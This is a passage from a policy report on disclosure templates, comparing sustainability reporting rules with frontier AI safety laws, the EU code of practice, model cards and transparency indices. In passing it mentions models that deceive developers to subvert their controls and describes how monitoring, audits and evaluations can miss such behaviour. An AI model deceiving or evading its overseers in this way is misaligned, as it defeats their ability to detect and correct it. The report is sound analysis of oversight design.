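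The size of the effect is a reason for caution. Main Market companies in the sample invested an average of 3.9% of assets in intangibles, so an effect of the estimated size would raise the average company's investment to 9.5%. Main Market companies are larger and older than those on AIM and may simply have recovered faster from the financial crisis. Park got similar results with matched companies and with a different control group, but acknowledges that these checks may not remove every bias and that the sample is small.

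The rule may not have led to much new measurement. Companies reported measures such as mystery-shopper scores and numbers of eye exams, which they had probably been collecting already. Loss-making companies also tended to write more about strategy, perhaps to distract readers from their results.

### Europe's sustainability standards

The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) combine numbers and description on a much larger scale, covering subjects from emissions to workers' wages. Companies first used them to report on 2024. About 11,700 companies had to report in that first round, according to IMD's *The good, the bad and the ugly*.

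A company first uses a materiality assessment to decide which subjects matter enough to report, so it doesn't fill in every field. A subject is material if the company has a significant effect on people or the environment in that area, or if the subject could significantly affect the company's finances. For example, a furniture maker might report on logging because its timber comes from old forests, and on carbon taxes because they would raise the cost of drying the wood. If it found that microplastics met neither test, it would leave those fields out.

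This assessment could teach a company more than filling in the fields does, because the company can't honestly dismiss a subject without looking into it. It can also become an expensive exercise in scoring hundreds of possible effects that everyone knows are minor.

#### What the first reports were like

EUKI's *Europe's sustainability reporting rules are working* summarizes Frank Bold's study of early reports. Frank Bold is a group that supports the rules. The study found that the rules had brought sustainability, finance, operations and legal staff together to discuss risks with their leaders, but that companies still disclosed little about the decisions that followed. Reporting on climate risk was uneven, and companies in central and eastern Europe lagged behind western ones in identifying the risks. Rajabally (2025), also writing for Frank Bold, says in *Progress in companies' sustainability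 reports* that standardization has made reports clearer and more comparable.

Cost was the main complaint. EFRAG, which drafts the standards, estimated that simpler ones would save companies €3.7 billion between 2027 and 2031, or about 34% of their reporting costs. This implies that reporting under the original standards would cost around €11 billion over that period. The savings estimates appear in the memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), which revised the standards.

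The memorandum also mentions a risk that auditors "inadvertently encourage" companies to report unnecessary information or spend too much on the materiality assessment. Auditors have much the same incentive as the lawyers who draft US risk factors, because they are far more likely to get into trouble over a missing item than an unnecessary one. In November 2026 the Commission began consulting on standards for these audits (Sustainability Online, *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards*, 2026).

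#### The 2026 revision

The Commission adopted the revised standards on 3 July 2026. They cut the number of mandatory datapoints (individual items) by more than 60% and the total number by more than 70%, according to XBRL International's *Europe adopts slimmed-down ESRS and voluntary standard* (2026). They favour numbers over narrative and let a company assess materiality from the top down, starting with its business as a whole, so that it needn't examine every possible effect separately. A company may now report immaterial information only in defined circumstances.

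The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, could reject the revision but not amend it. Neither objected before the scrutiny period ended on 4 September, according to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026). The standards came into force on 10 November and apply to financial years from 2027, according to XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law*, though companies may use them a year early. A separate directive now requires only companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million to report, according to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn't Going Away* (2026).

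#### Box-ticking or information?

XBRL International, a nonprofit that promotes digital reporting, describes the revision as a move from a checklist to trust in companies' own judgment. But 29 signatories warn in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report on CSRD implementation highlights how transparency obligations drive meaningful change* that weaker standards would make greenwashing easier.

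In *Revised EU Sustainability Reporting Standards Adopted*, Frank Bold praises EFRAG's simpler draft as more likely to produce meaningful reports. It objects to the Commission's later changes, which it says remove information without saving companies much work.

One of these changes means companies no longer have to report on microplastics that form when plastic products break down, which Frank Bold says make up 69–81% of microplastics in the oceans. The Commission cites feasibility, but Frank Bold replies that EFRAG's draft asked only for a description, so companies had nothing to calculate. The American evidence suggests that companies would have used a lot of standard wording in a purely descriptive field on a subject that is hard to measure, so the loss may be small.

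The change to emissions reporting looks more serious. The Commission now lets a company choose whether to count emissions from sites it controls financially or from sites it operates. Suppose a company emits 100,000 tons a year from sites it both controls and operates, and also has financial control of a plant that emits 40,000 tons but is run by another firm. It can report either 140,000 or 100,000 tons. The Commission wanted to align the rule with global standards, but the choice makes companies harder to compare. She's results suggest that disclosure works partly because companies can be compared.

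Under the third change, companies now have to report human rights incidents only if they are substantiated and verified. This may discourage companies from investigating complaints, because a complaint that nobody investigates stays unsubstantiated and doesn't have to be reported. Frank Bold says its research shows that companies less committed to human rights already tend to report fewer incidents.

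A preference for numbers doesn't guarantee that anyone uses them, either. Some companies set an internal carbon price, a notional charge per ton of carbon dioxide that they can add to a project's cost when deciding whether to invest. IMD found that energy companies often published such a price without a clear rationale or any connection to their investment decisions.

EFRAG concluded that its draft would save money without significantly affecting the people who use the reports, but also said the benefits to them are hard to quantify. Both sides are therefore arguing about a loss that nobody has measured. Better evidence won't be available for some time, because the first reports under the mandatory new rules will cover 2027.

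### When descriptions change practice

In both California and Britain, outsiders read companies' descriptions and could act on them. The study by She is the better evidence that this mattered, because companies subject to the same law responded more strongly when they faced more pressure. In Britain, the regulator reviewed companies' strategy reports and pushed them to go beyond generic statements. Park thinks this helped, but can't separate its effect from that of the rule itself.

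What companies must disclose also matters. California requires them to say what they do about five fixed topics, so a campaigner can see which retailers don't audit their suppliers. The US risk-factor rule requires a company to describe what might go wrong, which it can do without checking anything, and a vague answer may protect it better in court. These conditions are tentative because they rest on only two successful rules, but they are worth checking in any template that consists mostly of prose, such as an AI developer's safety framework.

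A template can produce standard wording and little else when organizations can answer it without measuring anything. For example, a city may want its school kitchens to weigh their waste. If it asks them to describe their approach to waste, a kitchen without a scale can still write a full page. If it asks who weighed the bins last month and on how many days, that kitchen has to either lie or admit that nobody weighed them.

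## What must frontier AI developers disclose, in what form, and who checks it?

The companies that train the most capable AI models began publishing safety documents before any law required them to. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a developer tests for and how it will respond to given results. A model report, also called a system card, describes the tests and safeguards for one model. Lawmakers have since begun to require both. *California SB 53* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that not all developers were reporting consistently and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was needed, but the law standardizes much less than the finding suggests.

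### California's ten topics

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the safety duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to report on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or evades its developer's control. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

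A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and risks from the developer's own use of the model. The law doesn't set the thresholds or name a test. The Basel Committee would call this requirement a table rather than a template, because it mostly calls for prose.

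Suppose two developers must describe their threshold for biological weapons. The first writes that it assesses whether the model gives meaningful help to people without training. The second writes that it will recruit 100 novices, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and add safeguards if the group with the model completes at least 20% more laboratory steps. Both answers cover the topic, but only the second commits the developer to a specific measurement.

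The second developer has also taken on more legal risk. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company it applies to, though a lawsuit from the state could do more damage than the fine. If the second developer recruits only 60 novices, it has clearly broken its promise, while it is hard to say what would break the first developer's. Companies have a similar reason to keep the risk warnings in US annual reports vague.

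A developer can also weaken its framework, but it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. Outsiders can then see the change, as they can in a trial registry's edit history.

The pace of change in AI is a reason not to fix a test in law permanently, but it doesn't explain why the law doesn't require developers to disclose basic facts about whatever test they run, such as how many times they ran it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. For example, a test written into a statute in 2025 might have been too easy for every leading model by 2026.

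#### The report on each model

A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report. Seven of the report's items apply to every frontier developer: the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. These are defined fields, but a developer can fill them in without measuring anything.

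Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under their framework. These are the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for, so a developer that promised little testing has little to summarize. The law doesn't require scores, sample sizes or an account of elicitation, which is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's best performance. Without that account, a reader can't tell whether a model scored low because it is harmless or because the testers made too little effort.

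#### Incident reports

SB 53 comes closest to a fixed template in its form for critical safety incidents. The form has four fields: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Developers must send it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

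Most of the qualifying incidents involve death, injury or large-scale damage, which a developer would probably hear about anyway. The exception is a model that deceives the developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer must report such cases too, but will find them mainly by monitoring its own models. Since the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that keeps few records of what its models do will have fewer incidents to report. Polinsky and Shavell describe this kind of incentive to avoid finding out.

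The law offsets this only slightly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The framework must also describe how the developer identifies incidents. Neither provision sets a minimum amount of monitoring.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical in the two states. The main difference in reporting is the deadline for disclosing an incident, which is 72 hours in New York, according to *New York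 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad, so the department might be able to turn some of the topics into defined fields without a new statute. It also supervises banks, so it has experience with detailed forms.

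Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect on the same day as New York's law. The documents it requires are much like California's, but from 2028 it also requires an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

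### Europe's two forms

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the rules were to become enforceable in August 2026 for new models and a year later for existing ones.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a template called the Model Documentation Form. It has fields for the model's names, release dates and licences, its architecture and size, the inputs and outputs it handles, its intended uses, how the developer trained it, where the data came from, and how much computation and energy the training took. Many of the descriptive fields have a recommended length, from 20 words on the architecture to 400 on the training process.

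The form also specifies who may see each item and how precisely.

| Item | EU's AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computation used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
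| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| How the developer cleaned its data | Description | Description | Description |

Companies that build on the model receive their share of the information without having to ask, but regulators must submit a request that states its legal basis and purpose. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information but doesn't require them to.

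The energy field seems the most likely to cause new measurement. A developer that rents its computers may never have known how much electricity they used. It may enter an estimate. If the company that owns the computers won't supply the necessary data, the developer may enter "N/A" but must disclose what kind of information it lacks. That is better than a blank because it shows the regulator where to look.

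A related field covers how much computation the model needs to perform a task. Because the developer chooses the task and the hardware, a precise number can still be useless for comparison. If one developer reports the computation needed to generate 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) and another reports it for a million, the second model will look far more demanding even if the two are equally efficient.

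None of the fields asks for the result of a safety test. Those results go into a different document.

#### The safety and security model report

Developers of the most advanced models have further duties under the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Those who sign the code's safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release such a model. The European Commission's list of contents is long, and much of it concerns how the developer knows what it claims to know:

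- A description of the model, how people use it, and the principles the developer intends it to follow.
- A detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.
- Estimates of each systemic risk, including a comparison between the model with its safeguards and the model after full elicitation.
- All test results relevant to the risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and, where applicable, scores for humans.
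- At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
- The access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had.
- The safeguards and their limitations, along with plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The random samples are a simple way to catch a bad test. Suppose a model scores poorly on a hacking test because a software tool crashed in half of its attempts. The chance that at least one of five random attempts includes a crash is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If the tool crashed in a tenth of the attempts, the chance falls to about 41%, but the AI Office can ask for more samples. A developer that picked its own examples could avoid showing any crashes.

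The code leaves many decisions to the developer, including most of the choice of tests and how much risk to accept. But it requires full evaluations to be accurate in the test setting, informative about the world outside it, and reproducible. It suggests ways to show this, such as using large enough samples, repeating tests under different conditions, and keeping test questions out of the training data. This regulates measurement directly, which SB 53 mostly avoids.

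The code also governs when developers measure. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, for example after a given amount of training. In its framework, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have already reached. It must also generally update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months.

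After learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The reports eventually cover nine items, including the root cause and any pattern of near misses. According to the chapter's introduction, a developer can't reconstruct all this afterwards because the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten, so it has to start keeping records before anything goes wrong.

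The EU's AI Office gets the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The public gets only a summary, with sensitive details removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, the public gets essentially the whole transparency report, but developers need only summarize its safety content.

Developers may end up writing for several of these rules at once. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, drafted its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53 and developers' existing policies. The example could help a company that has never written a framework, but it could also lead to a lot of boilerplate, since a company could adopt the wording without doing the tests.

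### Federal proposals

No federal law had replaced the state rules by late November 2026, but members of Congress had proposed several versions of one. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July and still in committee in September, would require published frameworks that meet federal minimum requirements (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Senators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

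The SAFE AI Act would let states go further than the federal rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling". The bill's sponsors released only an outline in November, and the full text is still to come, so it isn't clear how specific the reporting requirements would be.

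The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (H.R. 8094, 2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, looks the most like a template but has attracted less attention. It lists specific items, including performance on public or industry-standard benchmarks. A commission would decide what developers must publish and require a machine-readable format. Anyone could then compare the same field across developers, as readers of bank disclosures can. But developers can easily prepare for public benchmarks, and many of these are weak measures of catastrophic risk.

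### Voluntary questionnaires and proposed standards

In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, launched a voluntary reporting framework for AI developers. It follows up on a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed on in the Hiroshima process. Companies answer a common set of questions on subjects such as risk evaluation, security and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers so readers can compare them. But most of the questions ask how a company does something, and a company can answer in general terms without giving a figure.

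Researchers have proposed more detailed standards for reporting tests. *STREAM* (2025), for example, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it choose which tests to run, but they are asked to explain how each test relates to a real threat, which version of the model they tested, what they did to elicit its best performance, how its score compares with human performance, and what results would have changed their conclusion. To answer that last question well, a developer has to think about what the test can show. Answering it before the test would work much like registering a clinical trial's primary outcome.

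*Audit Cards* (2025) applies the same idea to the people doing the testing. It proposes that evaluation reports state who the evaluators were, what they examined and how, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed their work. California requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which a developer could cover in one sentence. The EU code requires much of what these two proposals include, but in a report that the public doesn't see in full.

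The instruments differ most in whether a developer could comply without learning anything.

| Instrument | Required test | Required method | Numbers | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Whatever the developer's framework promises | None | None on safety | Ten topics, summaries of assessments |
| EU documentation form | None | Developer explains its own | Model size, data, computation, energy | Training, data, uses |
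| EU Model Report | Yes, mostly of the developer's choosing | Standards of rigour, no fixed procedure | Test results, risk estimates | Reasons for release, safeguards |
| OECD framework | None | None | Few | Almost everything |
| STREAM | None | Developer explains its own | Scores and human comparisons | Relevance, elicitation, interpretation |

Only the EU Model Report requires developers both to test their models and to meet a standard when they do. A developer could satisfy the OECD framework with documents it already has. STREAM would be demanding for a developer that tests carelessly, but a developer that runs no tests would have nothing to fill in.

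### Who checks?

California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but nobody routinely compares what developers publish with what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

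Employees are the most likely to know of a serious danger or a violation, and SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report one. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. These reports could affect what managers know more directly than the published documents do. A director who was warned in writing that a test was inadequate would find it hard to claim later that she didn't know.

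Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more sympathetic to the law in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. They see it as a way to generate evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own risk management and government bodies verifying their claims. But they conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

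In Europe, the AI Office reads developers' full reports, though it is unclear whether it has enough staff to do so. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Developers must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, as well as testing them in-house, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains, unless one of the code's exceptions applies. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the Model Report, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

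#### Auditing promises or auditing safety

Illinois is the first US state to require an outside audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Wilson Sonsini adds that the auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a "high-level summary" of the audit report.

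The audit mainly checks whether the developer complied with the law's requirements for frameworks. In the earlier example, an auditor could check whether the second developer recruited 100 novices. The first developer promised only to assess whether its model gives meaningful help, so it might pass by showing the auditor a short memo. Such an audit can expose decoupling, but it does much less about a framework in which the developer promises too little.

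The FRONTIER Act would address this for the largest companies. Besides an annual compliance audit, it provides for a licensed outside organization to assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate (U.S. Congress, *The FRONTIER Act*). An earlier draft, described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), would have had such organizations audit and assess large developers twice a year. Judging adequacy is harder than judging compliance because the assessor needs a view of what a good test looks like, and specialists still disagree about that. Assessors might also be too lenient with the companies that hire them, which is presumably why both versions would require them to have a federal licence.

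*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues more generally for outside audits: outsiders can't reliably tell whether developers' safety claims are true, so auditors need secure access to information that companies don't publish. It ranks audits by how much assurance they provide, from a time-limited check of one system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Access matters because an evaluator who can only send the model questions is more likely to miss an ability that its safeguards suppress than one who can switch off the safeguards or study the weights.

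#### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have begun to give outsiders that kind of access, though no law requires it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

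OpenAI followed in November with agreements that it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They cover METR and three other organizations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

These arrangements could show outsiders what a company measures internally, which no published form can do on its own. An assessor at a developer can see whether a test took place, whether staff repeated it after a bad result, and whether anyone with authority read the outcome. But these developers can choose their assessors and negotiate what they will look at, which a bank can't do with its examiners. Delays in publishing the findings matter most around a release, when customers may start relying on a model before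 they can read them.

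## Have AI documentation templates changed what developers test?

The rules in California and Europe are too new to have produced much evidence, but AI developers have had voluntary templates for years. Researchers proposed the model card in 2019 as a short, standard description of how a developer trained and tested a model, what it is for and where it may fail. A related template, the datasheet, describes how a dataset was built and what it is for. Nutrition labels helped inspire the model card, but no law required developers to write model cards, and nobody reviews them before they go online.

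Model cards are also less specific than nutrition labels about what to report. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original model card guidance doesn't say how to link each ability a developer claims to a particular test, set of prompts and scoring method. The guidance includes a section on ethical considerations but none specifically for safety tests.

### What developers write and what they leave out

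*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied the 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish an AI model, in October 2022. Only 42.8% had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify the sections in each of the 32,111 cards.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
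|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A developer can't train a model without choosing data and settings, so she already knows most of what goes in the training section. The evaluation and limitations sections take extra work, and at least two-thirds of the cards had neither. Only 26.9% of the cards with an evaluation section gave results there, which is about 4% of all cards. The share of models tested is probably higher, because a keyword search can miss results under another heading, and a developer may have run tests without publishing them.

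Over time, training sections became more common, while limitations and evaluation sections became rarer. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so the decline may reflect the habits of newcomers rather than developers growing careless.

Developers may not need to run a test to complete a section. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production". Another typical warning is that a model may have inherited the biases of the older model it builds on. That is probably true, but the developer can write it without checking for bias.

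The environmental section is an exception. Of the 639 cards that had one, 542 seem to have got it from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model, track its carbon emissions and write part of the card. Developers apparently wrote the section themselves for only 97 or so cards, about 0.3% of the total. The tools did produce new measurements, the second level of change, but mainly because they made measuring effortless. Liang and colleagues expect the figures to make developers more aware of their emissions, but they don't test whether anyone used the figures.

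### Do users reward a better card?

Developers might test more if a good model card attracted users. To find out whether it does, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models over the three weeks before and after.

In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29% (confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid the effect in the first batch. But the second batch started only a week later, so its three-week period also included Thanksgiving. Such different results make it hard to say whether users reward documentation at all.

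A Hugging Face employee wrote all 42 cards in the trial, spending about 40 minutes on each. If an outsider can write a detailed card of nearly 600 words in that time, a developer can evidently complete the template without running new tests.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how a person can understand the model's outputs or workings. The figure for evaluation is much higher than in the earlier study, which might reflect real progress since 2022. But the sample is small and the two studies use different categories, so they don't establish a trend.

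### Scoring the companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index puts more pressure on developers of foundation models (general-purpose AI models) by ranking each company publicly. The index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the energy it used in training. Two researchers score each indicator separately, and the company can then dispute the result or disclose more.

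| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies submitted reports, researchers compiled 6 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is the easier change to interpret, because the indicators stayed the same. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) found that companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without these disclosures, the average would have been about 44. The eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average, but the gains ranged from 1 point for OpenAI to 50 for the Israeli developer AI21 Labs.

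The fall in 2025 is much harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. For example, a company could no longer earn a point for saying its language model is capable of "text generation". The group of companies also changed, and fewer took part. Mistral, a French developer whose score fell by 37 points, submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

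Some companies became less open, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these for a newer model. Outsiders can't tell whether it stopped calculating the figures or just stopped publishing them.

#### Did companies find anything out?

Companies gave Bommasani and colleagues several reasons for leaving indicators unanswered. Often they had the information but didn't want to release it, for example because details of their training data might expose them to lawsuits. Sometimes they didn't have it, and producing it would have been costly. Large companies had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing anything. Sometimes another firm had the information, such as a cloud provider that knew how much energy its computers had used.

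Many of the new disclosures in 2024 needed no measurement. Several companies said they hadn't used outside workers to create training data. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about detecting AI-generated content, where it reported withdrawing an inaccurate detection tool.

The energy and emissions figures are more likely to reflect new measurement, since a developer has little other reason to calculate a model's carbon emissions. Writer, which makes AI for businesses, reported 207 tons of carbon dioxide and 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. It also reported using 1,024 chips for 74 days, or 910,000 chip-hours. Running that many chips for 74 days would take about 1.8 million chip-hours, so either half of them were idle on average or one of the numbers is wrong. A company can satisfy the indicators by disclosing a figure, so a rough calculation can be enough.

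According to Wan and colleagues, the 2024 edition also led companies to develop internal processes for transparency. These processes affect how companies gather and approve disclosures rather than what they test. Some companies told the 2024 team that they took part because customers had asked about transparency, which suggests that outsiders' interest mattered as much as the form.

Since the 2025 edition, a developer that lacks a figure can generally earn the point by saying so and naming the firm it depends on for the information. Like the "N/A" option in the EU's documentation form, this shows readers where to look, but it also removes a reason for the developer to obtain the figure.

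#### What the index shows about testing

The indicators on tests are the most relevant to safety. They show a steep drop from announcing a result to letting anyone check it.

| What the company disclosed about its main model, 2025 | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |
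| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |

The missing overlap figures matter because a model trained on the test questions may reproduce memorized answers. A high score would then be weak evidence of how well it handles new problems.

The gap between capabilities and risks already existed in the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), where companies earned 62% of the available points for capabilities but only 24% for risks. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good results on capability tests help sell a model, while results on risks may help someone sue the company.

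All of this evidence concerns the first level of change. A company that tested for risks but published the results a month after release would get no point, just like one that never tested. The index therefore can't show that nine of the 13 companies skipped risk tests, and a rise from four to eight wouldn't prove that more companies had started running them.

### Scores without the settings

A test score means little without the conditions that produced it. Suppose two laboratories give the same model the same mathematics problems, but one cuts off each answer after 2,000 tokens and the other after 30,000. The model might score 55% in the first and 80% in the second, because the shorter limit often cuts it off before it reaches an answer.

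Reuel, Chim and colleagues built a system, described in *EVALUATION CARDS* (2026), that collects about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models and flags missing information. They checked whether each result included the maximum answer length and the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. For tests in which the model works as an agent, they also checked for the test's plan and limits. At least one of these basic items was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method.

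For 180 pairs of a model and a test that both developers and independent testers had reported on, independent testers supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic items, and developers supplied 0.0%. This comparison is useful because the models and tests are the same, but it doesn't show that developers test less carefully. Every test runs with a temperature and a length limit, so developers could usually look these up even if they didn't report them. Some settings may also appear in documents that the system didn't collect.

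These items are far less demanding than STREAM's criteria for describing elicitation. A developer that omits the temperature may still describe its elicitation well in a long safety report, so the missing settings can't be used to predict how model reports would score against STREAM.

For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result, so independent checks were rare. In 181 cases, several organizations had reported on the same model with the same test and scoring method, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of those differences could be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't allow for random variation. Even so, readers would often need the missing settings to work out which score to trust.

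Dhar and colleagues filled in a template for models they did not develop, using the developers' published material. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 11 results for abilities such as mathematics and coding, but the sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments contain only "N.A". Their card for OLMo 2, another small model, lists nine ability results and one safety score, without explaining how the score was calculated. Readers can easily see a gap when fields like these are blank, but they can't tell the reason for it.

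*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. A fully completed template could have the same problem if the developer chose which of its tests to include.

### Early signs from the new rules

The 2025 index works better as a baseline for the new rules than as a measure of their effects. The researchers gathered most of their information before the EU's code of practice came out, and California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

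Companies that had signed the EU code, including one that signed only part of it, scored 11.2 points higher than the others. This gap doesn't show that the code increased disclosure. Wan and colleagues think the code hadn't yet affected how much companies disclosed, and companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign. Signatories' scores also ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, helped write the code, so he was partly assessing his own work, though the team's claims about its effects are cautious.

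Training data should provide a clearer test. Companies earned only 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their data, and eight of the 13 earned none. The EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the AI Office, whether or not they sign the code. A sharp improvement in disclosure would show that a mandatory template can get developers to disclose information they hadn't volunteered. It would be weaker evidence that they had started measuring anything new, because a developer should already know much of what it trained its model on.

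The most promising sign of a change in testing is that Google's safety framework now includes harmful manipulation, which the EU code lists as a systemic risk. Wan and colleagues treat this as evidence that the code has influenced what companies disclose. Google may have been planning the addition anyway, and the addition is itself a change in reporting rather than testing. But it goes further than publishing an old figure, because naming a risk gives outsiders a reason to ask how the developer tests for it. To establish the second level of change, they would need to know whether Google began testing for manipulation because of the code or was already doing so.

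## How should a frontier AI safety template be designed to improve internal testing?

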